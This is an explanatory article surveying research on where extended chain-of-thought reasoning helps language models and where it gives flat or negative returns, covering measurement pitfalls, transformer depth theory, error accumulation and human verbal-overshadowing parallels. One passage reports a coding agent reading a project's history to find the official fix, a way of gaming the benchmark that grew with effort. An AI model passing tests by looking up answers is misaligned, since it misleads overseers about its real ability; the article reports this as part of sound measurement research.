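# Which capabilities are not improved by extended chain-of-thought reasoning

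## What extended reasoning is and how its effect is measured

Extended reasoning means letting a language model write out long working before it answers. This makes models much more accurate on some problems. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on the thirty problems of AIME 2026, an American high-school mathematics contest. Its accuracy was 55.3% with reasoning switched off and 99.7% at a high setting. Other abilities improve far less. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of close visual inspection, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became no more accurate when it spent 31 times as much per item.

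It is hard to predict which abilities will behave like the contest and which like the visual test. Writing more can help a model because it uses more computation and can look back at its intermediate results. But the model also builds on any mistakes it has already written, and writing more can't supply a fact it never learned. The effect is also hard to measure, because researchers compare long and short reasoning using several methods, which address different questions, and common scoring errors can make reasoning look useless or harmful when it is neither.

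### Tokens, traces and effort settings

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including text the model has already written. A chain of thought (CoT) is text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and a reasoning trace is the chain of thought from a single run. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it.

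Users first obtained chains of thought with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Developers train reasoning models to write long chains without being asked. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant training method, which has two stages. The model first imitates worked examples, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model earns the reward for correct answers that a program can check, such as the final number in a mathematics problem.

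Most developers now let users choose a reasoning effort. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. The setting is only loosely linked to the length of the reasoning trace. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" in *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, and it affects replies and tool calls as well as reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides at each request whether to reason at all, and no level guarantees that it will. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), raising the effort changed how often Claude Opus 5 reasoned on a set of forced-choice questions, but not how deeply. The model wrote no reasoning at the two lowest levels, and reasoned on 11.2% of prompts at "xhigh" and 21.8% at "max".

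The same effort label also works differently across models. Sun and colleagues note that Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords in its instructions, and, during training, the developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget. "High" on one model is therefore not equivalent to "high" on another. Careful studies, such as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), count the tokens a model actually used rather than relying on the level requested.

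One way to use more computation on a question is to generate a longer chain, which Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) call sequential scaling in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Another is to generate many separate answers in parallel and keep the most common one. A later step in a chain can use or correct an earlier one, but parallel answers are generated independently, and a vote among them helps only if the wrong answers vary.

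Reasoning affects how much a model's wrong answers vary. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Strictly, extended reasoning means a single longer chain, and an experiment that lengthens the chains and adds more samples at the same time cannot separate their effects.

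### Four comparisons that answer different questions

The oldest experimental design compares prompted CoT with a direct answer from the same model, and a large meta-analysis has pooled results of this kind. The comparison shows whether writing out any steps helps that model on that task, but not whether ten thousand tokens beat one thousand. It is also getting harder to run on the newest systems, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none" and Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error when a user tries to disable its thinking. Even where reasoning can be turned off, the work may shift to additional model calls. On terminal tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 21.5 model calls per task with reasoning off, against 5.4 at low effort.

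Other studies compare a reasoning model with a counterpart that never had the reasoning training. This comparison helps a buyer choose between two products, but it is weak evidence about reasoning. Althoubi points out that such models can differ at once in training data, later training, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and size. The reasoning training can also change behaviour by itself. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning made models less inclined to decline questions that have no answer. If a reasoning model invents more facts than its counterpart, the cause may be mainly what its training rewarded rather than the length of its trace. Althoubi avoided the problem by using one set of weights with a reasoning switch. An earlier researcher had tried the same on a commercial service but found that the provider accepted the switch and ignored it.

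Of these designs, only running one model at several effort settings isolates the amount of reasoning in a finished model, because the weights and questions stay the same while the setting changes. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, did this with 200 questions. The score of OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while that of Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Since both models answered the same questions, the effect of more reasoning depended on the model as well as the task.

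The design best isolates the effect of reasoning when the model answers in a single reply. When the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, effort also changes what it does. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol repair software in an environment where the project's history could reveal the official fix. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh". With the history removed and network access restricted, its success rate at "xhigh" dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from looking up the answer.

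The approach that takes the least work keeps the reasoning setting fixed and compares short traces with long ones. It is probably common because any batch of runs supplies the data, but its results are the easiest to misread.

### Why long traces look worse than they are

A hypothetical test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A model spends 500 tokens on each easy question and 5,000 on each hard one, and reasoning raises its accuracy by five percentage points on both kinds.

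| Questions | Tokens per trace | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 500 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 hard | 5,000 | 45% | 50% |
| All 200 | 2,750 on average | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Reasoning helped in every case. The short traces are right 95% of the time and the long ones 50%, but this 45-point gap is entirely due to difficulty. Harder problems produce both longer traces and more errors, so trace length and error rate rise together although neither causes the other. Because of this confounding, someone who sees only the traces may wrongly conclude that the model ruins its answers by reasoning for too long.

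Real data show the same pattern. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), a study of logic problems, reports that accuracy fell from 94.66% among the shortest outputs to below 40% among the longest, and interprets output length as a sign of difficulty.

An obvious fix is to compare responses to the same question. In one set-up, Gema and colleagues draw five responses to each question, rank them by length, and plot the accuracy of each rank. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) applied a similar control to ten reasoning models and found that shorter traces were still more accurate than longer ones for the same question.

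This removes difficulty as a confounder, but chance differences between runs of the same question remain. A run that makes an early mistake may go on longer because of it, so the mistake may explain both the length and the wrong answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested this by pairing a short and a long trace of the same question that followed the same plan, with the longer at least one and a half times the length of the shorter. Before the pairing, one small Qwen3 model showed a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy. Once the plan was fixed, the link shrank to about zero; across thirteen independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer trace was half a percentage point less accurate. However, this control discards every pair in which longer reasoning led the model to a different plan, and a change of plan is one of the main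 ways further reasoning could help or hurt.

How strongly long traces are associated with wrong answers also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 answers into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, scored 93.3% in its best group and 44.4% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best. A rule for judging answers by trace length may therefore work for one model and fail for another.

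### Flat and negative returns, and what can imitate them

The return to extended reasoning is a model's accuracy at a higher effort minus its accuracy at a lower effort on the same questions. The return is flat if the difference is within measurement error, and negative if accuracy falls by more than that error, which is also called inverse scaling in test-time compute. Gema and colleagues count a trend as positive or inverse only if accuracy changes by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals do not overlap. They classify a change of less than two points as flat, and a larger change with overlapping intervals as noisy.

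Many published reversals belong in the noisy class. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at the "high" setting and 73 at "xhigh". Sun and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals appeared about as often as expected by chance. Small tests also make flat results less conclusive. The visual test on which Fable 5 did not improve has 85 items, so at an accuracy near 10%, a single score has a margin of error of about six points either way. The result rules out a gain as large as the one on AIME, but not a modest one.

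A score near its ceiling also looks flat. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, which leaves three points for any amount of reasoning to win. Althoubi shows how badly this can mislead, in a comparison of majority voting over eight samples. Voting added 1.1 points to the accuracy of reasoning models and 3.5 points to that of the others, so the others seemed to benefit three times as much. But the reasoning models had started at around 95%. Dividing each gain by the room available,

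$$\frac{\text{acc}_8 - \text{acc}_1}{1 - \text{acc}_1},$$

gave 0.250 for the reasoning models and 0.249 for the rest, and Althoubi withdrew the threefold claim. The floor has a similar effect. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on questions a model nearly always solves or nearly never does, and mattered mostly on those it solves some of the time. A test made up of the two extremes would show a flat return whatever the ability.

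Truncation can produce a false negative return, and a huge one. The reasoning and the answer usually share one limit on output, so a long trace may hit the limit before any answer appears, and the grader then marks the question wrong. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems with a cap of 512 tokens. It scored 93.1% answering directly and 56.9% with reasoning on. Only 37.4% of the reasoning runs finished, and those were right 99.0% of the time; the runs cut short were right 31.8% of the time. The total follows:

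$$0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% \approx 56.9\%.$$

With a cap of 2,048 tokens the gap closed. (The 99.0% flatters the model somewhat, since problems that take few tokens tend to be the easy ones.)

Such losses also happen outside deliberate experiments. *Same question, different history* (2026) audited language models on disputed historical credit, and GLM-5.1 used so much of its output limit on reasoning that it gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases. Anthropic warns customers that higher effort makes the problem worse, and OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high. All 65 runs that overflowed a model's context window, the total text it can hold, were Qwen's, so running out of room is an obvious possible cause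 of the drop, though not a proven one. Spending limits can have the same effect. Sun and colleagues followed a benchmark rule that fails any software repair costing more than $5, even if the code passes, and expensive high-effort runs are the most likely to exceed that limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends counting how many runs hit the cap before trusting any score.

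The last source of false returns is the program that extracts the answer from the response. Before Althoubi excluded responses from which no answer could be extracted, one model seemed to give twenty different answers on a test with four options. Wang and Reid found that graders that search a response for a matching string could have false-positive rates of 50% to 64%. A longer trace mentions more numbers, so it is more likely to contain the right one by accident, which would inflate the measured benefit of extended reasoning. A grader that accepts an answer only in one fixed place understates the benefit when a higher reasoning setting changes the layout of the reply. Althoubi therefore reports each accuracy alongside the share of responses from which the grader could extract an answer.

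## Why written steps help calculation more than other tasks

Even in well-designed measurements, written reasoning improves calculation much more than most other tasks. Part of the reason is that nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it must produce a token. A long calculation may need more operations than that.

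### A fixed number of layers for each token

To choose its next token, a transformer passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on every position at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. A model with 100 layers therefore has about 100 sequential stages between the question and the first token of its answer, however hard the question is. Wider layers let the model do more work in parallel at each stage, but they don't add stages.

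Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. When the model writes a result such as "17", that token becomes input to the first layer, and the model can run all its layers again using that result. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call the length of this whole computation the "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

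Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, sharpened the definition and approximated the depth of a standard transformer as

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

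where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width (how many values represent each token) and $S$ the length of the text. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Twice as many layers would double it, while twice the width would add less than 5%.

No open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and depth has grown slowly for years. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Developers have increased sequential computation by having models write more.

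Some newer designs could loosen the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times per token, and a latent-reasoning model passes its internal state forward instead of words. A model's measured depth can also depend on what counts as readable text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that refines a block of text over repeated passes. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable standard model if the intermediate drafts are counted as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are counted as readable.

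### What the proofs establish

Only some problems can be split into parts that many processors can solve at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra processors don't help even if the total work is the same. The paper's hypothesis is that many important problems, including mathematical question answering and the simulation of physical systems, are like the hard puzzle, and that progress on them requires more sequential computation.

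Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's gain from written steps depends on the number of steps relative to the input length, $n$.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve (the class $TC^0$) |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most; still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
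| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can, meaning a device that reads symbols in order and updates one of a fixed set of states |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | With any polynomial allowed, exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

A few written steps on a long input therefore add little, while steps that keep pace with the input add a clear new ability.

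Feng and colleagues proved that a similar contrast holds for school mathematics. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length, but one with five layers and a fixed width can write out the solution one operation at a time. They also trained small transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two other problems. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on worked steps could solve the problems and also handled longer inputs.

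Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that $T$ written steps let a transformer of fixed depth reproduce any logic circuit with $T$ gates. They then trained transformers on modular addition, which parallelises well and so should not need the steps, and on three problems thought to be serial: combining a series of reorderings, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit. A shallow model could solve the serial problems with written steps, but without them models needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

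These theorems assume standard conjectures in complexity theory, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier text. The theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. Liu and colleagues add that a problem may require serial computation in the worst case even if most instances that arise in practice have a shortcut or a good enough approximate answer.

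A lack of layers can't fully explain why written steps help. Many grade-school word problems take only a handful of steps, far fewer than a large model has layers, and written reasoning still helps a great deal on them. The likely reason is that trained models do not learn to do in one pass everything their layers could, and that writing lets them use simple operations they have learned well.

### The baseline from 2024

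If written steps mainly supply computation, they should help most where an answer depends on a series of exact operations. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this by screening 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared CoT prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without, although scores at that level left ample room for improvement.

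They also ran their own comparison on 20 datasets and 14 models. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 41.6 on the harder MATH. On commonsense questions and reading comprehension it was close to zero. In knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, 59 of 182 model-dataset pairs still showed a statistically significant gain. But 26 of those were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and its harder successor MMLU Pro, both of which include mathematics.

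To find the source of the MMLU gain, Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. The sign is a crude and partly circular marker of mathematical questions, because a question counts as mathematical if the model happened to answer it with an equation. It identifies when the model calculated, rather than a fixed type of question.

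Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The model first turned a word problem into a short Python program. It then either stated the result at once, worked through the program step by step, or ran it in a Python interpreter. For many models and datasets, having the plan accounted for less than half of the gain over a direct answer. Working through the steps produced strong scores, and the interpreter did better still in most settings. So CoT helped mainly by keeping track of intermediate values, which ordinary software does more reliably.

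All of this concerns prompted models from 2024 and earlier. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, reasoning models also set sub-goals, check results and go back to try another route. Researchers who studied their traces attribute the improvement to more varied solution paths rather than to more accurate single steps. Reasoning models make effective use of nearly the same number of layers as the models they started from, so the extra computation comes from the longer text.

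Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training adds new ability. In some of the surveyed experiments, the original model solved as many problems as its reasoning version when given enough attempts, which suggests that training only made existing solutions more likely. In others, the reasoning version produced solutions that the original never did, but only when earlier training had taught the component skills.

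RLVR also depends on checkable answers, which are most plentiful in mathematics and code, where CoT already helped. The gap between calculation and other abilities may therefore have widened partly because developers could train reasoning more easily in those areas. If longer reasoning does not improve some other ability, the reason could be that models have had little training in reasoning about it.

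### Missing computation and missing information

The numbers in 47 × 83 are all a model needs to work out the product. If it answers incorrectly without writing out steps, it has failed to do some of the necessary work, and writing the steps gives it a chance to do that work. Written steps can't help a model work out a stranger's birthday if the date appears in neither the prompt nor the training data.

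This can be put exactly. Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $x$ the prompt, $\theta$ the model's weights and $Z$ the reasoning trace. The model generates $Z$ from $x$ and $\theta$, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Given the prompt and the weights, the trace therefore reveals nothing further about the fact:

$$I(W; Z \mid x, \theta) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The equation holds for a trace of any length. It stops applying once the model can search the web, because the search results come from outside. A calculator, in contrast, supplies computation but no new evidence.

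The argument is sound, but it only covers what an ideal reasoner could learn from the trace. Unlike real models, an ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion that the prompt and weights support. StrategyQA is a set of questions that require several unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A model may have stored roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, and still compare the two more reliably after writing them down. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites a proposal by Madaan and colleagues that CoT works partly by bringing relevant knowledge into the text. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why intermediate text can make a correct answer more likely even when the steps do not carry out an exact procedure.

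The evidence that reasoning helps models reach stored knowledge is mixed. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, ten of fourteen models improved on StrategyQA, but there was no overall improvement on MuSiQue, where the answer also requires linking several facts. Experiments on factual recall measure this benefit more directly.

CoT added almost nothing on a reading comprehension test, even though the passage contained the evidence, so missing information also can't explain some of the cases where CoT fails to help. Most likely, one pass through the model's layers was already enough, or the remaining errors came from misjudging the passage, which writing more text does not correct. When success depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words, as in tacit learning, the written steps may not describe the relevant features.

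If a reasoning trace adds no new evidence, accuracy should stay the same. For accuracy to fall, the reasoning must make the model use its existing evidence less effectively.

Bogdan (2026) proposes in *Free Energy Heuristics* that when a reasoner cannot tell how reliable its evidence is, each further consideration may add more noise than signal while also making the reasoner more committed to a view. The best policy would then be to stop after one or two strong clues. Bogdan preregistered the hypothesis and the threshold for success, then tested seven models on 45 questions at five reasoning lengths, with five repeats of each combination. On questions where the evidence was of uncertain reliability, such as one-off forecasts and open dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). It did not lower accuracy on matched questions with definite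 answers.

The random assignment of lengths makes this better evidence than a comparison of naturally long and short traces. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. "Accuracy" is also hard to judge on a dilemma. One of Bogdan's examples asks how to allocate a single ventilator between two patients, and longer reasoning tends to move back and forth between ethical frameworks. A grader will count that as a loss if they value a firm position, but may not if they value balance.

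### Why accuracy can fall again as a chain grows

Calculation too can suffer from excessive length, because every written step is another opportunity for error. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a model divides a task into $n$ steps and each step goes wrong with probability $1/n^2 + 0.01$. The first term shrinks as the steps become smaller and easier. The second is a fixed risk, such as miscopying a number, that comes with any step however easy. If a single error ruins the answer, the chance of success is

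$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2} - 0.01\right)^n.$$

| Steps | Error per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 55% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 2% | 82% |
| 20 | 1.25% | 78% |
| 40 | 1.06% | 65% |

As the number of steps grows, success rises and then falls, because two steps are each too hard, while forty are each about as reliable as they can be but give forty chances for an error. A harder task requires more steps. If the first term is $4/n^2$, the best chain has about 20 steps and succeeds 67% of the time. A stronger model needs fewer. If the first term is $1/(4n^2)$, the best chain has about 5 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. The initial rise depends on the assumption that halving a step cuts its error to a quarter. If it only halved the error, splitting the task would help much less.

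In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 competition problems. The best length fell as models got stronger, from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for the version with 72 billion. With the smallest model, the best length was also greater for harder questions. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports the same two trends, and shows the trend for model strength in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families.

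Early mistakes may still confound these comparisons. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers to add a series of numbers and controlling how many additions each step performed. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. When they then applied reinforcement learning to a model trained equally on all the lengths, it shifted towards the 5-step solution. Extra length caused errors here, but the model was small, did one narrow task and had no opportunity to check its work.

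In these accounts an easy step carries the same risk wherever it comes in the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the risk grows, because a transformer finds it harder to pick out the current state as its own text accumulates. They gave models puzzles in which the solver must rearrange a list by swapping neighbours. Their estimate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is an error of 2% per step at the start, rising by 0.1 points with each step:

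$$P(\text{no error in } d \text{ steps}) \lesssim e^{-0.02d - 0.0005d^2}.$$

This gives 78% at 10 steps and 50% at about 22, close to the measured accuracy, which is expected because the numbers were fitted to the same data. Across twelve models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell below 50% on puzzles whose shortest solution took between 19 and 31 moves. On puzzles of more than 20 moves, the models solved 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% with an exact search program.

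Guo and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning causes these failures, but their results do not establish that. The falling curve comes from comparing puzzles of different difficulty, not different amounts of reasoning on the same puzzle. When they encouraged the models to reason for longer, accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.6 to 1.2 points. They also ran the reasoning models only at medium effort. The experiment is good evidence that long, exact calculations go wrong without a tool, but it only weakly supports the idea that a model would do better by writing less.

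How soon the curve turns down depends largely on whether a model can correct itself. In the simple model above, a single error makes the final answer wrong. If checking caught nine out of ten of the slips that occur at a fixed rate, leaving a risk of 0.001 per step, the best chain would have about 32 steps instead of 10 and would succeed 94% of the time instead of 82%. Reasoning models do check their work, although Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these checks mostly confirm the answer the model already had. On problems with one exact answer, even occasional corrections can add up over a long trace. An uncertain judgement has no exact answer to check against, so a model that rereads its reasoning has little evidence of which step to change.

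## Pattern learning and perception, where deliberation can also hurt people

People can often recognise a pattern they cannot describe, and in some experiments they did worse when they had to put their reasons into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues' *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) used these experiments to predict where a chain of thought would hurt language models. The researchers expected harm only where the cause of the human failure should also affect a model.

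### What happens when people explain themselves

In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules, known as an artificial grammar. He did not mention the rules until afterwards, when he asked participants to sort new strings into those that followed the rules and those that did not. They did better than chance but could not state the rules. Psychologists disagree about whether such participants learn an abstract version of the grammar or just the short runs of letters that tend to occur. According to Liu and colleagues, telling people to look for rules lowered their scores in some later experiments but not in others.

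Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported a similar loss for faces in 1990. Their participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery and spent 20 minutes on another task. Some then described the robber in writing for five minutes, while the rest did something unrelated. Everyone then tried to pick the robber from eight faces that fitted the same verbal description. Among those who had written a description, 38% picked correctly, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

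Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with plans registered in advance. Their *Registered Replication Report* (2014) found that people who described the robber straight after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to pick the right face than the control group. With a 20-minute delay before the description, as in the original, the gap was 16 points. The effect is real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends heavily on timing. Schooler's commentary, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), suggests that such details may explain some of the earlier trouble replicating it.

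The evidence on choices is weaker. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate five strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others gave reasons for an unrelated decision. Ratings from the students who explained their reactions to the jams correlated with those of trained experts at 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the others. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and analysing their reasons also moved their choices away from expert opinion.

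The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have relied on a blurred memory. Five students in an early version of the study explained each jam as they tasted it and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to be conclusive. Expert opinion is also a debatable standard for what a student likes.

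### Six human failures tried on models

Liu and colleagues adapted six tasks on which people had done worse when they deliberated. They prompted models, mostly from 2024, either to give only an answer or to reason first, and compared the results. They expected CoT to hurt performance on the first three tasks below but not on the last three.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoT |
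|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Matching faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Labels with exceptions (passes needed; fewer is better) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Contradictory statements (largest question set) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Tilting glasses | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Choosing an apartment (average of three difficulty levels) | 61% | 63% | 64% | 76% |

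In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings from one grammar and judged whether a new string followed the same grammar. Half of the new strings were invalid, each differing from a valid string by one letter. CoT lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 23.1 points in seven of the eight models tested with and without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

The most quoted figure is a 36.3-point drop, which compares two different models. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them when answering directly. GPT-4o itself fell from 94.0% to 62.5% on 440 questions when prompted to reason, a drop of 31.5 points within a single model.

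A small invented grammar shows how reasoning could cause such a loss. Suppose the examples are MXR, MSSXR, VPKN, VPPKN, MXTKN and MSXTPKN, and the new string is MSXTKR. A model might write down the rule that strings begin with M or V and end with R or N. The new string fits this rule, as do all six examples, so the model accepts it. But in the examples K is always followed by N, and the grammar allows nothing else there. A judgement based on familiar letter pairs would correctly reject the string.

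A stated rule can also be too narrow, and once it is in the text, the model bases its answer on it. From MSSXR, for example, a model might infer that a string with a double S must end in R. It would then reject MSSXTPKN, even though the grammar allows it and every pair of neighbouring letters in it has already appeared.

A model could instead write out the letter pairs. Fifteen strings of up to eight letters contain at most 105 adjacent pairs, which a current reasoning model could check one by one. If the loss comes from settling on a poor rule too early, better reasoning could remove it.

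The task with exceptions gives more direct evidence that rules are the problem. A model assigned ten vehicles to class A or B, saw the right answer after each guess, and repeated the list until it made no mistakes or had completed 15 passes. One feature suggested either a cold climate (for example, "drives on glaciers") or a warm one, and this predicted the class about 80% of the time. The licence plate identified each vehicle exactly, and three other features were irrelevant. GPT-4o labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With CoT, it stopped improving at about eight out of ten, even though the correct labels were already in its prompt. It would get the same score by applying the climate rule and ignoring the exceptions.

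CoT did help on the first pass, when a general rule was the best guide available. The CoT prompt also differed in inviting the model to guess if it was unsure. That may have added some errors, but it would not explain why accuracy levelled off at the rule's success rate.

For the face task, Liu and colleagues generated images of 2,500 people. Each question showed one face and five candidates, all matching in race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so a description based on those features fitted every candidate. All six models lost accuracy with CoT, by 2.0 to 14.4 points, though one drop was not statistically significant. The two weakest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that every image showed the same person, so their losses are weak evidence about perception.

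### Which human limits models share

Results on the other three tasks were less uniform. In one, people who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Most models were close to chance on this task when they answered directly, so they had little accuracy to lose, and GPT-4o gained more than 40 points from reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were more accurate when answering directly, and reasoning lowered their scores by 4 to 8 points on the two larger question sets.

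In the glasses task, the solver judges how full the second of two differently shaped glasses must be for both to pour at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of movement, and chain-of-thought reasoning did not significantly change the performance of any of the five tested. With only 100 questions, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

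The apartment task came from a study in which people saw 48 statements about four apartments, for one second each. They chose better after a distraction than after deliberating, supposedly because deliberation overloaded their working memory. Models could reread every statement, and three of the four models did better on average with CoT. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse, but largely because it often failed to return an answer. The answer key added up ratings GPT-4o had given each statement, so the task was closer to addition than to predicting a real tenant's choice.

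The human result behind this task may not be real. Many researchers could not replicate the advantage of distraction, according to The MIT Press Reader. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. If deliberation does not hurt people on this task, the models' gains are not evidence of a difference between people and models.

Liu, Geng and colleagues reported no negative effects of CoT on these last three tasks in the 2024 version of their paper, but described the effects as mixed in the final version (2025). Findings about where deliberation hurts people still helped identify tasks where CoT hurts models. They compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons gathered by Sprague and colleagues, and found that CoT hurt performance more often, and by more, on the tasks drawn from psychology. However, the 50 results come from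 only six tasks, so they amount to far fewer than 50 independent tests.

When people and models both fail, the causes may differ. The timing effect in the face replications suggests that describing a face interferes with a person's memory of it. A model still has the original image in its input while it reasons, so it has no fading memory to disturb. It may share only the other problem, which is that words describe faces too coarsely. The vehicle task suggests that explaining leads both people and models to favor simple rules, but only people have to remember the ten labels.

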